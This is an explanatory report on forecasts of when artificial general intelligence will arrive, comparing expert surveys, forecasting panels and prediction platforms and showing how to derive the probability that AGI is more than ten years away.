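# When AGI will arrive: forecasts, the chance that it is more than ten years away, and what that chance means for personal plans

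## What a forecast of AGI's date states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that does most human work at least as well as people do. Several companies are trying to build one, and AI researchers, forecasters and the companies themselves publish estimates of when somebody will succeed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND. They found that expert forecasts had shifted in five years from the middle of the century towards the near term, and that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

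People in the field call a forecast of when AGI will arrive a timeline, and in conversation they usually give it as a single year. The forecaster actually holds a probability distribution, with some credence (the probability a person gives to a claim) on each year in which AGI might arrive, and usually a bit on its never arriving. For anyone deciding how much to save, or whether to start a long degree, the probability that AGI arrives more than ten years from now or never is more useful than the single year. In this report, that probability is called the later-than-ten-years credence. Counted from December 2026, the ten years end in December 2036.

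Forecasters rarely publish the chance that AGI is more than ten years away. A reader can usually work it out from their published forecasts with simple arithmetic, after checking what each forecaster meant by AGI.

### Which AGI

Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of AGI in current use, from doing most jobs as well as a typical person to changing the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If one definition includes every requirement of another and adds more, AGI cannot arrive sooner under the stricter definition, so a consistent forecaster must give it at least as high a chance of being more than ten years away. Each added requirement can therefore only move the date later or leave it unchanged, though the size of the change is mostly unknown.

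Physical work is probably the biggest extra requirement that some definitions of AGI include. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers only "primarily non-physical" occupations. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), which compares published forecasts by well-known researchers, also covers only cognitive labour, and FutureSearch acknowledges that the shared definition is a bit of a stretch for some of those researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by contrast, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task, including physical ones such as wiring a house, better and more cheaply than human workers.

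Definitions also differ in whom the machine must outperform and on how much of the work. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks. FutureSearch's definition covers only "most" cognitive labour. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) instead used a conversation test in which the machine competes against expert-assisted humans from the top 5%, and judges try in good faith to identify it. If a definition covers every occupation, a single one that is hard to automate can delay the date by years.

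Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For the narrower tasks in the same survey, feasible meant that one of the best-resourced labs could build the system in under a year if it chose to, so a milestone can be feasible before anyone has built it. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a commercially available system, which adds whatever time a company spends on testing or on deciding whether to sell at all. But the Institute is less strict about cost, allowing a system to cost up to five times as much to run as human labour, while the survey's HLMI has to be cheaper than people. Because neither definition is stricter on both points, a reader can't tell from the wording alone which date should come first.

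Somebody also has to recognise AGI when it arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of its expert panel agrees that it exists. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses the date on which the system is first publicly described. On its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, the question's author and two AI experts vote on disputed cases. Disagreement generally delays recognition, but a panel that applied the criteria loosely could declare AGI too early.

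That Metaculus question sets a fairly low bar (a Turing test, a language-comprehension test, school mathematics and one old Atari game). Metaculus also has a harder version that includes general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the harder version is too strict, because robotics is lagging and a machine might do remote office work long before it qualifies. It also argues that the criteria are too lax, because they don't test whether a machine can pursue a long project, so one that qualifies might still be no use in most remote jobs.

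Some definitions of AGI don't refer to work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI system's mental abilities with those of a well-educated adult in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory. A system could pass this test but lack something an employer needs, or do most jobs well but fail the test because its long-term memory is weak.

Forecasts can differ even when they describe nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could automate all tasks and others when machines could automate all occupations. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations seem to be made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The researchers called the result surprising and could not explain it. Because the wording of a question may shift a forecast by decades, a difference of a few years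 between two sources deserves little attention.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad timelines* that forecasts of AGI can be useful even though the term is vague. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers on the plain can plan for when they will be inside it, even though they could not agree at its edge on the moment they entered. In the discussion below the essay, he adds that precise definitions also cause problems. If AGI means replacing 99% of fully remote jobs, the forecast depends on when the last few jobs are replaced, and people may keep some of those for legal reasons unrelated to what matters about AI. He prefers a vague threshold tied to large consequences. One critic there replied that people will then dispute for years whether it has been crossed. That is also true, and it is a reason to expect Ord's concept to become less useful as the date approaches.

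### The curve behind the year

Once the threshold for AGI is fixed, a single curve can give the full forecast. This curve is the cumulative distribution F(t), the probability that AGI has arrived by the end of year t. It starts near zero and never falls. A percentile is a year read off the curve. The 25th percentile is the year in which F reaches 25%, and the 50th is the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are the quartiles. The probability that AGI has not arrived by the end of year t is S(t) = 1 − F(t), called the survival function. The probability that AGI is more than ten years away is S(2036).

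If the forecaster allows that AGI may never arrive, F levels off below 100%, at the chance that AGI ever arrives. Forecasters at Samotsvety have put that chance at 80–90%. The chance that AGI never arrives is easy to overlook because many forecasts give dates only on the assumption that it will.

In December 2026, a hypothetical forecaster might give a 90% chance that AGI ever arrives and, if it does, quartiles of 2031, 2036 and 2050. The quartiles describe only the 90% of cases in which AGI arrives, so her overall probability of AGI by each date is 0.9 times the stated one. Her chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, though people will quote 2036 as her median. The remaining 55% is her chance that AGI takes more than ten years or never arrives.

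| End of year | If AGI ever arrives | Chance it has arrived, F | Chance it has not, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 25% | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| 2036 | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 2050 | 75% | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Ever | 100% | 90% | 10% |

Her true median date, when F reaches 50%, is between 2036 and 2050. A straight line between those two rows puts it at about 2039. She has no 95th percentile because her F never reaches 95%.

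The Forecasting Research Institute publishes a chance that AGI arrives before 2100, then quartiles for its date if it does. Multiplying that chance by 25%, 50% or 75% gives the approximate overall chance of AGI by the corresponding quartile date. The product is not any one person's forecast, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gives quartiles for the whole crowd that already account for the small probability of dates after 2199, so they don't need this adjustment.

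Ord instead divides a forecast into periods. On his reading, the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after, leaving 24% for later. The last of those terms ends in January 2037, within three weeks of the ten-year mark, so the 24% can be read directly as the approximate chance that transformative AI is more than ten years away.

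A bare year is much harder to use because it can mean several things. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that it can't sensibly be the average arrival date, since the average is undefined if "never" has any probability at all. The year may be the median, or the single most likely year, which comes earlier than the median when the forecast has a long tail. It may also be the year by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving, which 80,000 Hours uses to compare groups of experts. The scenario *AI 2027* confused many readers this way. When it came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and that of his co-author Eli Lifland was 2031. One of the authors explained, under Ord's essay, that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing and still seemed plausible enough to keep. The milestone can change too. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts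 have changed since AI 2027*, one entry gives Kokotajlo's 2027 as the date for automating 99% of fully remote jobs, and another gives it simply as the date for AGI.

### Bringing an old forecast up to date

Some of the best-known forecasts are several years old, and part of their credence lies on years that have since gone by. Where AGI in the forecaster's sense has not arrived by the end of 2026, that part has to go, and the rest has to expand until it adds up to 100% again. In symbols,

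P(after 2036, given not by 2026) = S(2036) / S(2026).

This is the ordinary formula for conditional probability. If AGI comes after 2036, it also hasn't come by 2026, so the numerator is S(2036).

Suppose the invented forecaster had made her forecast at the start of 2024 and put 9% on arrival by the end of 2026. Then S(2026) is 91%, and if AGI has not arrived by that date, her credence that it will not arrive by the end of 2036 rises from 55% to 0.55 / 0.91, or about 60%. Her chance of "never" rises from 10% to 11%. The correction is small because she gave arrival in those three years only a 9% chance. It is larger for a forecaster who gave 40% by the end of 2026 and 80% by the end of 2036, whose credence in a later date or never rises from 20% to 0.20 / 0.60, or about 33%. The division can only raise the credence that AGI is more than ten years away or leave it unchanged.

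A forecast made in 2023 about "the next ten years" runs to 2033, so a reader in 2026 who wants to know about the next ten years has to extend it to 2036. Moving the whole forecast forward, so that "ten years away" in 2023 still means ten years away in 2026, is a mistake because the original forecast already covered the three years that have passed without AGI.

Forecasters also use the hazard, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived earlier. At a constant hazard of 5% a year, the chance of no AGI within ten years is about 60% (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). A constant hazard of about 6.7% would make that chance 50%. The invented forecaster's hazard, calculated from the table, averages 5.0% a year up to 2031, 6.6% from 2032 to 2036, and 3.7% from then to 2050. This rise and fall is common in real forecasts.

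Tom Davidson built a forecast entirely from hazards in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He began with Laplace's rule, a formula for events that have never happened. Under this rule, after n failed attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2). Counting each year since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched the field, as an attempt gives about seventy failures. The hazard for 2027 is then 1/72, or 1.4%, and the credence that AGI is more than ten years away is 71/81, or 88%. Davidson saw severe problems with this calculation and replaced it with a family of rules in which the user picks the chance of success in the first year and how quickly failures lower that chance. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* points out, the answer then depends very heavily on the first-year figure, which rests on a subjective choice of comparable cases.

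Dividing by S(2026) accounts only for the fact that AGI has not arrived, but forecasters have seen much more evidence than that. For example, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the chance that AI fully automates AI research before 2028, because progress that year was not fast. The post allows a reasonable case that 2025 raised the chance of this happening by 2033, since a measured trend in the length of tasks AI can do had held up, but does not find that case strong enough to outweigh the lack of fast progress. A forecaster's newer forecast is therefore better than the formula, which is useful when no newer forecast has been published.

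### When only two percentiles are public

Forecasters often publish only two points on the curve, such as 25% by 2032 and 50% by 2045. The end of 2036 lies between these dates and F can only rise, so the chance that AGI is more than ten years away must be between 50% and 75%. Assuming a straight line between the points gives about 67%, and assuming a steady hazard gives 66%, so the choice between them hardly matters.

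The assumption about how a forecaster spreads probability across years matters much more when both stated points lie on the same side of 2036. If a forecaster gives 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, the chance that AGI arrives after 2036 is at most 50%. The forecaster might put nearly all the remaining probability on 2034 and 2035, or nearly all of it on the next century. Between the two points, the chance of arrival in any year, given that AGI has not yet arrived, is about 9.6%. If that rate continues, the chance of arrival after 2036 is 37%. If it halves after 2033, the chance is 43%. Both figures are guesses. If the 25% and 50% points both fall after 2036, the chance is at least 75%.

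Survey teams have to fill the same gaps. Grace and colleagues got three points from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to them, and averaged the curves. A gamma distribution always climbs to 100%, so a respondent who doubted that HLMI would ever exist appears to expect it very late. This distortion is probably minor for a ten-year question. Grace and colleagues also asked half of the respondents directly for the probability that HLMI would exist within fixed periods, usually ten, twenty and fifty years. Subtracting the ten-year answer from 100% gives roughly the later-than-ten-years credence without a fitted curve.

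### Claims that sound similar

Of the invented forecaster's 55%, 45 points are on AGI arriving after 2036, with half of those on arrival by 2050, and only 10 are on it never arriving. The 55% is easy to misread as doubt that AGI is possible. The difference between late arrival and no arrival matters a good deal to someone planning a thirty-year working life.

A median date after 2036 means only that the forecaster thinks AGI is more likely than not to be over ten years away. It doesn't show whether they put that chance at 55% or at some higher figure. Someone with a median of 2034 may still give 45% to an arrival after 2036, and someone with a median of 2060 may give it only 60%, if they put much of the remaining credence on the next few years. These two forecasts differ by fifteen percentage points, so it would be a mistake to treat the first person as sure that AGI will arrive within ten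 years and the second as sure that it won't.

The chance that AGI is more than ten years away differs from the chance that AI will have little effect in the next ten years. Sarma and colleagues separate the date when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the dates of its wide deployment and its measurable effects on jobs, productivity or security. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first and economists the last, so a prediction of AGI by 2030 and a prediction of no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be correct. After American factories began to electrify, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to respond. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and very capable AI might speed up its own adoption. Large effects can also come before AGI, however it is defined. A system that falls well short of AGI may still be dangerous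 if someone uses it to attack computer networks or design a pathogen.

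## Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

Surveys reach researchers who would never have published a forecast, though some of them may not have thought much about the question before being asked. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It has surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences four times since 2016, asking nearly the same questions each time. The Forecasting Research Institute keeps a standing panel of experts and sends them new questions every month.

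### Four rounds in eight years

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports the best-known survey from before the series, though its answers were collected in 2012 and 2013. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of reaching it around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. These answers predate almost all of modern deep learning, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

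AI Impacts uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for the stricter threshold described earlier, which covers every task. The 352 researchers who answered its 2016 survey gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, 45 years away. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents from Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74.

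The second round, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), ran from June to August 2022 and drew responses from 738 researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) put the 50% date at 2059, and Grace and colleagues later put it at 2060. Both dates are close to the one from the first round six years earlier.

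In October 2023, 2,778 researchers from six venues answered a survey by Grace and colleagues. Their forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous round. ChatGPT was released between the two rounds. The forecast also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, so the chance that it arrives after 2036 must lie between 50% and 90%. A straight line between the two points gives 72%, and a steady hazard gives 69%. Removing the credence on the years up to the end of 2026, which have passed without HLMI, raises the estimate to about 76%.

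The fourth round is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its respondents answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, describes the method in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at the same kind of venue in 2023, and 2,052 replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 answers. The 50% date for HLMI had moved to 2042.

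A median of 2042 implies only that the chance of HLMI after 2036 is at least 50%. A better guess needs an assumption about the rest of the curve. If it has the same shape as the 2023 curve, but compressed so that the 50% point falls 18 years after the survey instead of 24, the chance of HLMI after 2036 is about 65%, or nearly 70% if HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2026. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape.

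Across the four rounds, the wait until the 50% date fell from 45 years to about 37, then 24, then 18. Almost all of the movement in the date itself came after 2022, so the series doesn't show a steady trend to extrapolate. Extrapolating also has a logical problem, because if researchers could foresee that next year's evidence would make them expect HLMI sooner, they should expect it sooner already. The same researchers might still give a date in the 2030s today, since their answers are nearly two years old.

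For all the HLMI dates, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major negative disruption. The forecasts therefore exclude events such as a large war that stops research for years. Someone who takes that risk seriously would put the chance of HLMI after 2036 a little higher than the survey figures imply.

### Years, probabilities, tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and asks the others for the chance that it arrives within fixed periods. Respondents give later forecasts when asked for probabilities, although someone with a settled view would give the same forecast either way. In the 2016 round, the median answer was 40 years among respondents asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, but respondents asked for the chance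 of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

The published curve combines answers from researchers who were asked for the chance of AGI within a fixed period and researchers who were asked for the year by which it reaches a given chance. The same researchers would probably have given a lower chance of AGI within ten years if all of them had been asked for that chance directly. It's hard to tell which question gets closer to what people believe. Asking for the year with a 10% chance may push respondents to name a date fairly soon, while asking about a short fixed period may push them towards a token low number.

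Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a much larger effect. The 2023 answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and Portfolio reports 2042 and 2098 for the fourth round. The gap has shrunk from 104 years in 2022 to 69 and then 56, but it is still far too wide to reflect a real difference in meaning between the two questions. A machine that can do every task can do every job made up of those tasks, so the date for occupations should, if anything, be earlier.

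Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the sets of questions besides the definitions. Only the questions about tasks included the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Respondents who forecast occupations also had to estimate when several particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, would be automated before they answered the general question. Picturing a surgeon probably makes full automation seem further away than thinking about "tasks" does. Neither difference looks big enough to explain a gap of half a century, and the researchers still regard the cause as unclear after the fourth round of the survey.

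Asking about occupations instead of tasks greatly raises the estimated chance that AGI is more than ten years away. In 2023 the forecast for occupations did not reach 10% until 2037, which implies at least a 90% chance of a date after 2036, compared with about 70% from the tasks question before any updating. Both questions went to researchers from the same pool, in the same month, and concerned what should be nearly the same event. For the fourth round, stretching the 2023 curve in the same way gives about 90% for occupations.

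Headlines nearly always use the forecast date for automating all tasks. AI Impacts described its 2022 figure as "biasedly" leaving out the answers about occupations. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and combined the two sets of answers. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. It therefore implies at least an 80% chance that the date falls after 2036. Adamczewski recommends publishing two such points instead of a single median year, because readers too easily take the median for a prediction.

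Giving the two questions equal weight in the fourth round also produces about 80%. That is probably the fairest single number to take from the series, since nobody has shown that either wording is faulty. But the threshold is very strict, because both questions cover physical work and require AI to be able to do every task or every job. AI will probably be able to do most office work sooner, though the surveys can't show how much sooner.

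### Who answers, and how much they disagree

About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to the fourth round replied, and the other 90% may think differently. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. That is reassuring, but people with strong views about the future of AI may still have been more likely to reply. In the *FAQ* she wrote for AI Impacts in October 2025, Grace argues that people underrate how robust the surveys are because they misunderstand the method.

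Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because they publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its addresses. People at those companies tend to expect AGI sooner than academics do, so including more of them would probably make the forecast dates earlier. Sarma and colleagues warn about a bias in the other direction, since people who go into AI research may be unusually optimistic about what the field can achieve. Knowing how current systems work doesn't necessarily make someone good at predicting when future ones will arrive, and Sarma and colleagues also point out that experts have no track record on AGI itself, because it hasn't happened yet.

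In AI Impacts' plot of the 2023 survey, respondents' individual curves spread widely around the combined one. The combined curve is their average, so its 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 probably comes in large part from a minority who thought HLMI was very near, while most respondents gave much lower chances. Correcting for elapsed time by removing the probability assigned to the years up to the end of 2026 also reduces the weight of that minority, whose forecasts have done worst so far. This is appropriate if the combined curve is treated as one forecast and each respondent as a hypothesis about how AI will develop.

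A much smaller poll from October 2026, by the news site Cybernews, gave very different results. Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI, and defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Only 3.9% thought it impossible.

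These percentages count people, each of whom picked one period, so they don't show that the researchers give AGI only a 34% chance of taking longer than five years. Someone who picked "three to five years" may still give it a 40% chance of taking more than ten. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, another account of the poll, also reports that more than half of the respondents think AGI needs a technological breakthrough. Playtech puts the share at 52.4%. At least 19 of the 103 must therefore have said both that AGI needs a fundamental discovery and that it exists or will within five years. Those views are compatible if the breakthrough is imminent or has already happened, but some respondents may not have thought about the two questions together.

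Still, the poll is a reason for caution about the AI Impacts dates. Its definition leaves out physical work and doesn't require machines to be cheaper than people or to master every occupation. Its respondents had also seen almost two more years of AI progress. Either difference could make the forecasts much earlier, and with only 103 respondents the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

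The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an early report on the project, says it aims to map the full range of views among computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, lists 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, it includes many people who study the effects of AI but don't build it.

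The most recent forecast of AGI comes from the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and when that would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

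Multiplying these gives overall probabilities. The chance of AGI by 2039 is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, so the chance that it takes more than ten years, and has not arrived by the end of 2036, is at least 80%. If the 20% is spread evenly over the years from 2027 to 2039, that chance is about 85%. The overall median is about 2057, later than the usually quoted 2050, by which the chance of AGI is only 40%.

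The superforecasters' figures allow a wider range. Their chance of AGI by 2047 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so their chance that it arrives after 2036 is at least 60%. Assuming a constant hazard rate from the end of 2026, that chance is about 78%. Their earlier median therefore changes the chance that AGI is more than ten years away by perhaps seven percentage points.

The multiplication is only an approximation, and it can be a poor one. Imagine a panel of three people:

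| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2039, if so | Overall chance by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| B | 80% | 15% | 12% |
| C | 40% | 25% | 10% |

The median answer is 80% in the first column and 25% in the second, and their product is 20%. But nobody on this panel gives an overall chance of 20%, and the median of the three overall chances is 12%. With other answers, the product could be lower than the median instead. "At least 80%" for the real panel is therefore a good estimate, not a strict limit.

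There is also some doubt about which definition the experts used. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the definition described earlier, with its 90th-percentile professional and its limit on cost. A footnote instead describes the first year in which a commercial system "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote's version is harder to meet because the system has to beat the best people, but easier in that it has no cost limit and "vast majority" leaves room for some occupations that machines can't do. The main-text definition probably applies, since the summary reports the results "according to this definition" directly after it.

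Other answers from the same wave suggest that experts see AGI as a long way beyond systems that are already very useful. The median expert expects that by 2030, twenty years before the median date for AGI, AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The experts also rated AI's technological importance for 2040, giving on average a 24% chance to an impact comparable with that of agriculture and 11% to one comparable with the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, but many panelists seem to think AI could change society enormously without meeting the Institute's definition of AGI.

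Panelists also revise their forecasts slowly. Between the summer of 2025 and spring 2026, experts who answered both times raised their average forecast of AI's importance in 2040 by only 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by about 0.4. If panelists change their AGI dates at a similar pace, the next wave is unlikely to bring the chance of a date after 2036 close to 50%.

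### The dispute over the scenario question

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, objected to how the Institute presented another of the panel's forecasts. The panel had considered several scenarios for AI in 2030, and the Institute's first report gave the one with rapid progress a 23% probability. But panelists had estimated what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, which the commenters argued is different from the probability of the scenario.

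They were right, because an average of the experts' answers can't separate two different views. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will pick the rapid scenario in 2030 and that the rest will pick something slower. Another might think there's a 23% chance that everyone picks it and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23%, but only the second expert's answer is a probability of rapid progress.

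The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism. According to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*, it changed both the report and the launch post, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

The AGI forecast doesn't have this flaw, because each answer is a probability of a definite event. But that event is an agreement among people, and sceptical panelists could withhold theirs for some years after a system first met the definition. An expert who expects this will give a later date for the agreement than for AGI itself. The panel's 80% or more is therefore too high as a probability for the technology, though probably not by much, given how far 2036 is from 2050.

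### The surveys compared

The last column of the table below gives the chance that AGI, by each survey's threshold, arrives after 2036 or never. The figures marked "perhaps" depend on an assumed curve, and those for the AI Impacts rounds also account for the time passed by the end of 2026.

| Source | Date of answers | Threshold | Median date | After 2036 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 | At least 50% |
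| AI Impacts, second round | June–August 2022 | Every task | 2059 or 2060 | At least 50% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Every task | 2047 | At least 50%, perhaps 76% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | At least 90% |
| Portfolio, on the fourth round | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 | At least 50%, perhaps 70% |
| Portfolio, on the fourth round | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 | At least 50%, perhaps 90% |
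| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Every non-physical occupation | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall | About 80% or more, perhaps 85% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Every non-physical occupation | 2047 if before 2100 | About 60% or more, perhaps 78% |
| Playtech, on the Cybernews poll | October 2026 | Wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | Three to five years away | Unknown; respondents chose periods |

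## Forecasting platforms, AI-safety specialists and AI companies

Most forecasts that put AGI before 2036 come from people who chose to make one: users of forecasting sites, specialists in the risks of AI, and heads of AI companies. They have usually thought about the question for longer than survey respondents have. But many took it up because they already suspected AGI was close, so it's hard to say how much of the gap between their dates and the surveys' comes from better thinking.

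### Metaculus and the prediction markets

Anyone can sign up to Metaculus and make forecasts, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. On a question about a date, each user spreads probability over the possible dates. The site combines these forecasts into a community prediction, which Metaculus describes as their median, with recent forecasts counting for more. Users don't bet money. They get a score for accuracy once the outcome is clear, which for AGI may take many years, so someone who made a forecast in 2021 and forgot about it has little reason to update it.

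The community prediction often does better than any single user because people's separate errors tend to cancel. Metaculus says this works only if forecasters don't all share the same bias. 80,000 Hours suspects that they do share one about AGI, since the people who forecast it on Metaculus seem to be unusually interested in AI.

The easier of the two main questions is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which the user Anthony posted. The harder one is about the "first general" system, and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces most of its criteria. For either question, a single system must meet all four conditions. The table gives the dates Metaculus showed on 26 October 2026.

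| | "Weakly general" | "First general" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to | An average of 90% on exam questions from many subjects |
| Mathematics or programming | A 75th-percentile score in the maths section of the SAT, an American college-entrance exam | Programming problems, with only the first answer counting |
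| Other | Learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play | Assembling a detailed model Ferrari from instructions |
| 25% date | 23 September 2026 | 26 March 2028 |
| Median date | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| 75% date | 1 November 2029 | October 2036 |
| After 2036 or never | Well under 25% | About 24% |

The 75% date for the first general system falls about two months before the ten-year mark, so the chance that it takes longer than ten years is just under 25%. In June 2026, Metaculus showed a median of February 2033 and a 75% date of June 2041, which imply a chance of about 37%. The median was still October 2032 in July, so most of the drop happened in about three months. Given how quickly the number changed, it is worth checking again before relying on it for a big decision.

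The 25% date for the weakly general system was already a month in the past when Metaculus displayed it. Some forecasters probably think an existing system qualifies but nobody has confirmed it yet. Others may not have updated their forecasts.

Critics have several complaints about the criteria besides those 80,000 Hours makes about robotics and long projects. To count as weakly general, a system must have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Companies train their models on enormous amounts of internet text, so a very capable model could easily fail on this technicality, or its developer might be unable to show that it passes. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it's the only one in which people actively try to make the machine fail.

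AI companies routinely publish scores on mathematics and programming tests, but they have much less reason to stage a formal Turing test or have a robot build a model Ferrari. Metaculus accepts demonstrations that are similar enough, but the official date could still be later than when a company could first have met the criteria if it had tried.

Another Metaculus forecast suggests that these details matter a lot. Metaculus users expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general one. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general system. Medians don't strictly add up, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the other. Still, it would be strange to expect superintelligence before general AI unless the later date for general AI comes from the robotics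 or from waiting for somebody to run the tests.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price works as a probability. Manifold, which uses play money, has several markets on AGI. *Forecasting AGI* describes a set of these, one for each of the next eight years, which is too short a period to show whether AGI is more than ten years away. These markets set the threshold for AGI at being able to do any intellectual task that a human can. *Forecasting AGI* describes this threshold as more subjective than Metaculus's but closer to what people mean by AGI.

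Manifold also has a copy of the harder Metaculus question, with an expected date in 2036, but only 23 people have traded on it, too few to count as separate evidence. The expected date is an average, which a small chance of very late dates can pull years past the median, so even with many traders, a date of 2036 wouldn't necessarily conflict with a median of 2030. Markets are badly suited to the question because someone who bets that AGI won't arrive before 2037 has to tie up their stake for ten years.

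### Samotsvety's forecast from January 2023

Eight forecasters from Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, estimated when AGI would arrive in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT came out. On average they gave AGI a 10% chance by 2026, 31% by 2030, 50% by 2041, 63% by 2050 and 90% by 2164. The forecast is now mostly useful as history, but some websites misdate it to January 2026, which makes it look current.

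Samotsvety defines AGI as success in a demanding conversation test. Drawing a straight line between the 2030 and 2041 figures gives a 59% chance of AGI after 2036. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, removing the 10% chance assigned to the period up to then raises the figure to about 65%. The eight forecasters had met to discuss the question, but their median dates still ranged from 2034 to 2060, and six were after 2036.

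Samotsvety warned that its forecasting record comes mostly from questions about politics and technology that had answers within a year, and that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part. The group thought AGI by 2030 was roughly 20% more likely if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips. If that 20% is a relative increase rather than percentage points, its 31% forecast would rise to about 37%.

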